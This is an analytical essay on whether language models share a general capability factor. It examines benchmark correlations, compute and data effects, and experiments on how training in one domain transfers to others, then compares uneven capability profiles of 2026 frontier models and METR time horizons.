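Burnham analysed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first principal component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive.

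The second component is much smaller, and Burnham calls it "borderline significant" by parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to agentic tests, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, such as operating a computer. It gives negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on this component are versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are from OpenAI.

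Burnham takes this "Claudiness" as some evidence for the contingent world, though he says it is not very strong. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a similar investment there. His method of filling in missing scores may exaggerate the resemblance between models from the same company, because a Claude model's missing score would often be estimated partly from the scores of other Claude models.

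Even a clear second component would rule out only the extreme deep world, in which developers can do nothing except raise one ability. Developers could still be raising a general capacity while giving a model extra practice at coding. Mutualism, for instance, falls between Burnham's two worlds, because there are many abilities but work on one improves the others.

Burnham finds better evidence for the contingent world in developers' heavy spending on specialised data, including simulated tasks from particular industries for reinforcement learning. This spending would be surprising if a rising general ability improved performance in those industries anyway. However, developers may be buying the data because training on it also improves performance in other areas.

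Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving broadly even in the contingent world, as long as developers can afford the data and computing power. But in that world they would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark, and progress would slow if the money ran out.

### Compute, data and targets

One obvious common cause is compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the model's training compute, release period and developer. It estimates that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 40% to about 60%.

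Compute matters most for the leading models. The best model in the last period, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best in the first, Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's. But across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores. Models from the same developer differ greatly in efficiency, even after adjusting for release date. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

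On a mathematics benchmark, this difference in efficiency grows from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. That would fit the contingent explanation, though they did not observe what the developers trained on.

Training data may also cause scores in different subjects to rise together, because a larger collection of web text usually contains more law, more chemistry and more computer code. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections, so their scores could correlate because of shared data rather than a shared mechanism. But training data can explain why some models do better than others only if its amount or quality differs between models.

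Krakauer also notes that companies optimise for known benchmarks, a practice with no close parallel in human testing. A rich company can buy training material for mathematics, law and programming, while a poor one can afford little of any. The rich company's models will do better on all three subjects, and researchers will find a general factor that partly measures the companies' budgets.

### Is compute an alternative to intelligence?

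Even if compute explains AI progress, we may still need the concept of intelligence, because compute could raise scores by raising a general capacity. Suppose a steam train uses one boiler to drive the wheels, heat the carriages and sound the whistle. Burning more coal improves all three by raising the pressure in that boiler. If each has its own boiler and the crew divides the coal among them, more coal still improves all three, but without any common pressure. Similarly, knowing how much compute was used doesn't tell us whether scores rose through one general capacity or several separate ones.

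One way to investigate is to compare models with similar resources. If some are still better than others at nearly everything, something other than resources must explain the difference. Kearns did roughly this by removing the effect of model size. But he did not remove the effect of how much text each model had learned from, so the remaining agreement between his tests could still come partly from compute, as well as from better data or a general capacity.

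Kearns's other evidence that model size produces the dominant factor is weaker than it looks. In the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. When he used a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100% and included model size in the analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But changing the scale without including size gave 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same result. So the new scale, rather than the adjustment for size, broke up the dominant factor.

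### How to tell the explanations apart

Burnham suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that nobody has trained for and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. If they do, the correlations can't all be due to developers targeting popular tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gives another reason to try this. All ten of its standard benchmarks correlate strongly with the general factor, which suggests, according to the paper, that many measure the same thing.

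It is hard to know which tasks are unusual for a model when companies don't disclose its training data. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing tasks before they see any scores and publishing all the results. Even then, a strong correlation between scores on old and new tasks would not favour a general capacity over mutualism or a pool of shared skills, since any of the three could produce it.

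Changing one ability and watching the others would be more informative, because the explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Likely effect of improving one ability |
|---|---|
| One general capacity | Broad gains if the training raises the capacity, but only local gains if it teaches a specific skill |
| Thomson's shared skills | Gains on the tests that use the improved skills |
| Mutualism | Gains in other abilities as they continue to develop |
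| Process overlap | Broad gains from improving an executive process, but local gains from improving a specific one |
| Separate work on each ability | Gains only in the ability that developers worked on |

Psychologists can rarely run such experiments on people, so Kovacs and Conway rely partly on evidence from brain damage. Depending on the area injured, damage can impair spatial ability but not verbal ability, or the reverse, which is hard to explain if people use the same general ability for both. Defenders of g can answer that the injuries harm specific abilities beneath the general one.

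AI researchers can intervene much more directly. They can switch off parts of a network and see which scores fall. They can also train two copies of the same model further with equal compute, one on mathematics and the other on general text. If the mathematics copy then did better than the other at law or medicine, neither extra compute nor separate training on those subjects could explain the difference.

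## Whether training in one domain improves others

Transfer between domains is the most direct test of the single-capacity view, because researchers can change a model's training and measure the effect instead of inferring it from correlations between finished models. If one capacity underlies performance in both mathematics and law, mathematics training that increases it should also raise law scores.

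If training in one domain improved performance in distant ones, that would be evidence against the view that skills are fully separate. It wouldn't show that a general capacity was responsible, because mutualism, the view that skills strengthen one another, also predicts such transfer. A single failure to transfer would be weak evidence against a general capacity, since the training may have taught only a trick specific to its domain. But if training on each of many subjects mainly improved that subject, a rising general capacity would explain little of the growth in AI capabilities.

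### The transfer ratio

A clean experiment compares a copy of a model trained on domain A with a control copy that gets equal compute on something else. Researchers test both on A and on a second domain, B, and calculate

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{B_{\text{trained}} - B_{\text{control}}}{A_{\text{trained}} - A_{\text{control}}}$$

Suppose the base model scores 40 in mathematics and 50 in chemistry, the control scores 42 and 53, and the copy trained on mathematics scores 62 and 57. Compared with the control, the trained copy gains 20 points in mathematics and 4 in chemistry, so the ratio of the chemistry gain to the mathematics gain is 0.2. A researcher without a control would compare the trained copy with the base model and find gains of 22 and 7, a ratio of 0.32, but three of those seven chemistry points would have come from any further training.

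A negative ratio means that training on A harmed B. The ratio is unreliable when A hardly improves, because dividing by a number near zero can give almost any result. Most published experiments compare the trained copy only with the base model, which can make transfer look larger than it is.

### Adding code and cell patterns to pretraining

Developers have long suspected that training on computer code improves a model's reasoning. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) cites several studies in which models trained partly on code did better at reasoning, even on problems in ordinary language. But finished models differ in many ways besides how much code they were trained on, so researchers have also deliberately varied the mix of training data.

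*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) distinguishes two ways to include code in pretraining data. In the competitive design, which Aryabumi and colleagues also used in 2024, the total amount of data stays fixed and code replaces some of the text. In the additive design, the model trains on all the original text plus some code. A gain on language tasks is more impressive in the competitive design, because the model has trained on less text. In the additive design, the gain might come simply from having more data.

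The effect of code seems to vary from test to test. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained on more code scored better on questions about science and social situations, but the extra code may have harmed reasoning about the physical world. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between scores and the share of code ranged from 0.25 to −0.68 in a model with a billion parameters. These correlations were estimated from only three proportions, and the paper warns that small models may not predict large ones. Still, if a single capacity were rising, we would not expect both gains and losses on such similar tests.

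The most distant transfer comes from data that contains no language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences of 12 by 12 grids, in which each cell changes its state at every step according to its neighbours. Each sequence follows a different hidden rule, so predicting the next grid requires inferring the rule from the earlier ones. After 164 million tokens (units of model input) of this data, the models were trained on text, mathematics or code in the usual way.

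The experiment was well controlled. Other copies trained on ordinary web text instead of grids, with the same number of tokens and the same compute, and the copies trained on grids predicted text better afterwards. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was about 4% to 6% lower than that of models that skipped the extra stage. They also predicted text better than models trained on ten times as many tokens of ordinary text in the first stage.

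Learning to find a hidden rule in a grid apparently helps a model find patterns in text. Lee and colleagues trace most of the benefit to the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. These layers are the kind of shared machinery Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. But the effect on reasoning was modest. On school arithmetic, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the gain in programming was not statistically significant. Grids with simpler rules helped more with code, while those with more complex rules helped more with mathematics and web text.

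Even transfer between closely related tasks can depend on direct practice during pretraining. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) taught models facts about how people are related and gave them examples of chaining those facts, such as finding the teacher of someone's brother. Models could chain some facts that never appeared in the examples, but their best accuracy fell as the researchers withheld more facts from them.

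### Reinforcement learning on one subject

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained another with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate long worked solutions from a larger model.

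| Test | Base model | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but one got better at programming and the other got worse, so a gain in mathematics is not a reliable sign of a gain in general capacity. Huan and colleagues also found that the words the reinforcement copy had become more likely to use were mostly logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while those for the imitation copy included many that were irrelevant to the task. A habit of reasoning in steps could help in several subjects, whereas imitating another model's prose may disrupt skills the base model already had.

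The largest and least trustworthy figures come from a test of planning. The reinforcement copy's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. But a third copy, which imitated short solutions, reached 69.3 although its average in mathematics had risen by less than five points, so better mathematics can't have been the main cause of the improvement in planning. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by percentage gains, on a scale where 100 means that the other tests gained as much as mathematics. The third copy scores 741.5 on that scale because its gain in mathematics was so small and the base model's planning score was so low.

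In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the clean design. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions that require knowledge of other subjects. They used the same settings and 40,000 problems for each copy. Training on mathematics also helped with code. But the mathematics and code copies both did worse than the base model on a group of tests in medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

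The third copy's results are harder to explain, because it improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge questions it had practised. It could not have transferred a skill it never gained, so the training must have changed something other than its knowledge of the subjects.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a model from a different family, and concluded that transfer was again weak. In both experiments, the gain in mathematics exceeded the change on the other tests by about five points. But the first model gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 on the other tests, while Llama gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 on the other tests. Describing both results as weak transfer obscures the modest positive transfer in Llama.

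### Which subjects benefit

The benefit of training on other domains also depends on the domain being tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters separately on 3,000 problems from each of six domains. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose readily after training on other domains. Scores in logic puzzles, reading tables and simulation (working out what a program will do without running it) improved mainly after training on the same kind of task. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores less on harder tests than on easier ones.

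Training on harder problems could also limit the benefit to fewer kinds of tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on difficult mathematics scored 21.7 on a competition test, compared with 15.8 when trained on a mixture, but its score on simple programming problems was 73.1, compared with 82.3.

They also compared their own 32-billion-parameter model, trained on all six domains, with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size trained mainly on mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher on competition mathematics, with 47.5 against 34.9. But it scored only 0.5 on zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, while the mixed-training model scored 45.2. Open-Reasoner-Zero's mathematical training seems not to have transferred to these puzzles at all, though some of the gap may come from answer format. The test gives credit for partly correct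 answers, so a model that guessed in the right format should usually score more than 0.5.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier work to newer and smaller models. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, and training on mathematics with the same budget raised them by 5.0. So simulation can benefit from training in another domain after all, but the size of the gain depends on the domain.

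Yang and colleagues also measured transfer inside the network. Each training step on domain A changes the parameters $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces errors on A. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients, which point in the directions that increase the errors on A and B fastest, then a small step of size $\eta$ changes the errors $L_B$ as follows:

$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) \approx L_B(\theta) - \eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

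The product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is positive when the two directions roughly agree, so a step that helps A also helps B. It is zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they conflict. If reinforcement learning mostly raised one general capacity, the directions for nearly all pairs of domains should agree. The direction for tables did agree with those for simulation, science and logic. The directions for mathematics and code agreed only weakly with those for the other domains and often conflicted with them. They agreed least with each other.

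This seems to contradict the transfer from mathematics to code that Hu and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues suggest that their base models had already seen so much mathematics and code that more practice improved only those skills. The equation also describes single small steps, and many steps together can have a different effect. Compared with a training schedule that gave every domain equal time, one that spent less time on mathematics and code still led to higher scores on most tests of both.

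### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Transfer is weakest in tasks where a model has to take actions rather than answer questions. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five simulated environments, including an online shop, a search engine and a household. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where a model had trained and by about 3 points on average in the other four.

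Within one environment, skills carried over well. The larger model was trained only on easy shopping tasks, and its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training with the search engine raised shopping scores by 18 points, because both require writing good search queries and picking out facts from long pages.

Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, had the opposite effect. The larger model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to rely on that list, which hurt its performance elsewhere.

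### Learning a skill or bringing it out

When training in one domain raises a model's scores in another, the model may have acquired a new ability, or the training may have brought out one it already had. Bringing out an existing ability is called elicitation. Similarly, a student who knows chemistry but leaves half the chemistry exam blank will score much higher if her mathematics teacher persuades her to attempt every question.

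*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that elicitation is common. The researchers trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics and another on general chat requests. The same reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer, scored the answers from both.

| Test | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
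|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 81.1 | 82.3 |

The model trained on mathematics scored 22.6 points higher in programming than the base model. That gain disappears when the comparison is with a copy given reinforcement learning on chat, so nearly all of it came from reinforcement learning itself rather than from the mathematics.

Yin and colleagues got most of the improvement in mathematics and programming from only 1,000 chat prompts, and an earlier model trained on 230,000 prompts did little better. A model can hardly learn to program from 1,000 chat requests, even if a few mention code. The base model had probably learned to program in pretraining but was using the skill badly. This explanation is more likely than the one a defender of the single-capacity view could give, that reinforcement learning on any subject raises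 the general capacity.

Cheng and colleagues cite results in which random or deliberately wrong rewards made Qwen models better at mathematics, even though such rewards contain no information about how to solve a problem. These rewards helped other families of models much less. Results from Qwen models, which much of this research relies on, may therefore exaggerate how much training in one domain improves others.

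One way to detect elicitation is to give the base model many attempts. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance ($1 - 0.95^{64}$) of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it lacks the skill altogether, extra attempts won't help. Cheng and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. The 32-billion-parameter base model never caught up. On zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models could not, but their training had included zebra puzzles.

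So the gains that spread most easily look most like elicitation, and the clearest case of new learning needed practice on the task itself. If that pattern holds in general, much of the apparent transfer is evidence that pretraining gave models broad skills, not that practice in one subject creates skill in another.

### Format, length and overlap

Some gains come only from formatting answers the way a scoring program accepts. Yin and colleagues checked for this by reading the errors on MATH500. Correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer accounted for only 1.8% of the base model's responses, and mistakes in reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so format explains little of that improvement. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) tested a model on school arithmetic, where the base model already formatted its answers correctly. Training it to find counterexamples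 to mathematical claims raised its score from 83% to 88%, which is real transfer, but from one part of mathematics to another.

Training in one domain can also improve performance in another that shares its format but little else. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that models trained on a lot of code are better at calling software tools because code and tool calls require the same brackets, colons and quotation marks in the same order.

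Models may also do better because they write more before answering. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics or science lengthened answers, while training on code, logic or tables shortened them. A model can learn to check its work, which is useful in many domains, without getting better at any single step. A fair comparison would give the control model the same amount of space to reason.

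Overlap between training and test problems is the hardest complication to rule out. Cheng and colleagues checked whether one problem's text contained another's, and removed 27% of their mathematics problems as a result. This check misses duplicates whose names and numbers have been changed. It also can't detect what the base model saw in pretraining, which may have included the full text of a test meant to come from outside the training domain.

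### What developers buy

Developers pay for specialised training environments, such as simulated office software in which a model practises accounting. Burnham counts this spending as evidence for the contingent explanation of rising scores.

Developers' purchases of specialised training environments are weaker evidence of low transfer than they seem, because buying can make sense whether transfer is low or high. Suppose a developer wants to improve ten kinds of office work, and each environment adds 40 points to its own kind. If the transfer ratio (the gain in each other kind divided by the gain in the trained kind) is 0.08, the first purchase adds about 3 points to each of the other nine, so the developer will want to buy the other nine environments as well. If the ratio is 0.5, the first purchase adds 20 points to each of the others, and the next may still be worth its price. The purchases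 do show that developers think specialised training adds valuable gains that general training doesn't, which is evidence against the extreme view that specialised work is useless.

Knowing how developers choose training environments would be more informative. If transfer is low, they should need an environment for every industry they care about and pay most for those covering lucrative industries. If it is high, they should prefer environments that teach the most widely useful skills, regardless of industry. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that environments with richer information and more complex planning transfer better, and that adding irrelevant details to the model's input also helps. A company could therefore buy an accounting simulator mainly to improve its models at other things, and outsiders couldn't tell without seeing its internal test results.

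### How far transfer reaches

The table compares several results, ordered from near to far transfer. The ratios are rough because they all use the base model in place of a control.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gain where trained | Gain where tested | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy shopping tasks (Xi and colleagues) | Hard shopping tasks | 44.0 | 60.1 | 1.37 |
| Mathematics (Huan and colleagues) | Graduate-level science | 26.1 | 15.1 | 0.58 |
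| Mathematics (Huan and colleagues) | Programming | 26.1 | 10.9 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics (Huan and colleagues) | Medical questions | 26.1 | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| One agent environment (Xi and colleagues, 7B average) | The other four | 41.5 | 3.4 | 0.08 |
| Mathematics (Hu and colleagues, 1.5B) | Code and knowledge questions | 3.1 | −1.8 | −0.58 |

Transfer is strong between easy and hard versions of the same task. It is also substantial between mathematics, science and programming, though much of that improvement may come from eliciting abilities the model already had. Transfer beyond those subjects is usually small and sometimes negative. These results fit partly shared skills better than one general capacity or wholly separate abilities.

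The main reason for caution is that these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while the leading companies' models are probably far larger and might share more machinery between subjects. There is little sign of this so far. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in the comparisons by Hu and colleagues, gains in the trained domain grew faster with size than gains elsewhere. Pretraining remains the best candidate for a general cause, since it gives a model the broad skills that later training brings out. But it covers nearly every subject at once, so broad ability after pretraining is not in itself evidence that learning one subject improved others.

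## How uneven capabilities are, and what predicts them

If language models' skills are only partly shared, as the transfer experiments suggest, the best model overall may not be the best at a given task. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It scored 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Both figures come from OpenAI's own comparison, which noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces.

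Astra's overall lead also depends on the index. Artificial Analysis combines a different set of tests into its Intelligence Index. In version 4.1.1, Astra came fourth with 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7) and two other Claude models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted this kind of disagreement between plausible scoring rules. But both indices put Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol.

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering show that Astra is stronger in mathematics. It scores 170 in mathematics, which is a record, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is three times its overall lead over Fable 5.1. The indices can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering because Epoch AI scales each one to the same level as the general index, as *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

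Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that most generations of Claude scored higher in software engineering than their general scores. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

### Profiles from November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, together with Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores, in per cent:

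| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding projects (FrontierSWE v2) | 65.5 | 69.9 | 61.2 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 41.4 | 51.4 | 53.9 |
| Scientific work (Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1) | 68.1 | 74.6 | 64.8 |
| Controlling a simulated two-armed robot (RoboDojo) | 29.8 | 64.9 | – |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the weakest of the three at coding and the strongest at business workflows. Astra is about 4 points behind Anthropic's model at coding but 35 points behind it at controlling a robot.

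The weakness on robot tasks also shrank quickly. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo, and its successor gained 37 points there, compared with about 14 in coding. Hindustan Times reports that the improvement extends to tasks on which Anthropic never explicitly trained the model. The single-capacity view predicts this kind of gain, but it could also come from training on other robot tasks or from better vision, which Anthropic lists among the model's improvements.

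Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and had more than double Fable's pass rate on a set of legal assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that the Agents' Last Exam scores weren't fully comparable. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings.

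The missing tasks probably don't explain the lead. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI says the new model scored 5.2 points higher, which implies that Fable 5.2 scored about 59%. Full marks on the nine missing tasks would have raised Fable's score by only about 3 points.

GPT-6.2 Astra is relatively weak at software engineering, as its predecessor was. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate, so the overall ranking reflects their priorities.

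### Why a strong general factor allows uneven models

The ADeLe Team, researchers who develop a method for building capability profiles, argue that it is inconsistent to credit language models with only one to three underlying capabilities while also calling them jagged. But a large general factor leaves plenty of room for unevenness. If two tests correlate at $r$ and their scores have a variance of 1, the difference between a model's scores on the two tests has a standard deviation of

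$$\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between tests. At that correlation, if scores on each test are standardized, the difference between one model's scores on two tests has a standard deviation of about 0.65. The difference between two randomly chosen models' scores on the same test has a standard deviation of about 1.41. So one model's scores typically vary from test to test by nearly half as much as different models' scores vary on a single test.

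This explains why successive generations of models are easy to rank but competing models are not. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are so far apart in general level that specific strengths rarely reverse their order. Most comparisons between Astra and Fable 5.1 depend on specific strengths, because their general levels are close.

### Time horizons in different domains

Percentages on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since a score of 30% on a hard test may reflect more ability than 60% on an easy one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated horizons for software and research tasks, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to nine existing benchmarks.

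The method assumes that the chance of success falls with the length of a task:

$$P(\text{success}) = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \log_2 \frac{h}{t}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the ECI. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's own tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

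As of March 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use, where a model operates websites and programs through their ordinary interfaces. If $\beta$ is 0.6 for both, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes for coding and 2 minutes for computer use would complete about 77% of coding tasks that take a person 25 minutes, but only about 10% of computer tasks of the same length.

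Horizons for computer use were nevertheless growing about as fast as those for coding, with a lag of around two years. (A fifty-fold gap takes between five and six doublings to close, or nearly two years at four months each.) We would expect parallel growth from different starting points if a common cause drove progress in both domains, but companies working on both at once could also produce it. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months, but it is separate from the language models, so its slower growth isn't evidence about whether their abilities grow together.

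The gap in computer use may have had a fairly narrow cause. OSWorld, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that knows which button to press but misses it will fail at tasks as different as payroll and holiday bookings. Poor clicking might not explain the low scores on the other benchmark, WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure. Computer use has improved since then. On a newer test, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how long the models worked, so they aren't time horizons.

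Some tasks have no meaningful time horizon, because their length has little to do with their difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolates from these results to estimate that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suggests that a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps than one about a short video. Even in freelance programming, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

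METR's estimates are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and METR had to assume a value for $\beta$ when a benchmark reported only an overall score. The selection also favours tasks that are cheap to run and score, which developers can most easily train on. Management and nursing, the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

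### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series Chollet began, places a system in an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve essentially all the games. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the model had two scores on this test, 62.7% and 99.9%.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the difference came from the harness, the software that manages the model's memory and attempts. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The other, a "provider adapter", lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves.

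Forgetting can make a player look much less intelligent on a test that rewards efficient play, even if her reasoning at each step is just as good. Suppose one of eight buttons opens a door. A player who remembers which buttons she has tried needs 4.5 presses on average, while one who forgets and keeps pressing at random needs 8.

The 99.9% score therefore measures the model and harness together. A customer who can use both may care most about that score. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, because rival developers can't use the adapter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The 37-point gap also fits Kovacs and Conway's idea of a shared bottleneck. Researchers could test this by running one model with both harnesses on a wide range of benchmarks to see whether the better harness helps on long tasks of every kind.

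### How much a closed gap reveals

Even the lower score is a large advance. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported that the best model scored only 0.5%. Anyone who had defended the task-and-goal view by citing unfamiliar games as a lasting weakness of language models would have been wrong within six months.

A general rise in capability probably doesn't explain the whole jump. Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models' capability was growing by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or roughly 0.28 in half a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, as in the earlier example, that would raise a score from 0.5% to about 1.1%. The slope would have to be about 21 for the same growth to raise the score to 62.7%. A benchmark can be that steep if its tasks are all about equally hard. If this one is less steep, models must have improved at this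 kind of game much faster than in general, perhaps because developers trained them on similar games after March.

Astra did well in unfamiliar games but was not equally strong elsewhere. It scored 41.4% on business workflows and 29.8% on controlling a robot, although percentages from different tests can't be directly compared. ARC-AGI-3's organisers caution that its closed, predictable environments don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

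Two cybersecurity tests offer a closer comparison because they cover the same subject. noze reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer problems may be harder, but the perfect score on the old ones didn't mean that Astra had mastered the subject.

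Another test of generality is whether AI systems can learn from repeated attempts. In July 2026, before Astra's launch, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a benchmark based on a complex board game and reported that AI systems struggled to learn from experience. If models trained on other tasks now improved at that game, it would be better evidence of generality than a higher score on ARC-AGI-3.

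### Two ways to build a profile

Hendrycks and colleagues built their capability profile from a list of abilities taken from human psychology, and the separate scores are more informative than the total. For example, GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new memories. A firm that wanted an assistant to learn its clients' preferences over several months would find the zero more useful than the total, and could look for a harness that saves notes.

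Psychologists derived the human list of abilities from differences between people. The ADeLe Team point out that factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone in a group has, or that everyone lacks. The list could therefore omit an ability that nearly all adults share, such as noticing that one has already asked the same question, even if models lack it. Factors found among language models have the same problem, because the population of models changes every few months.

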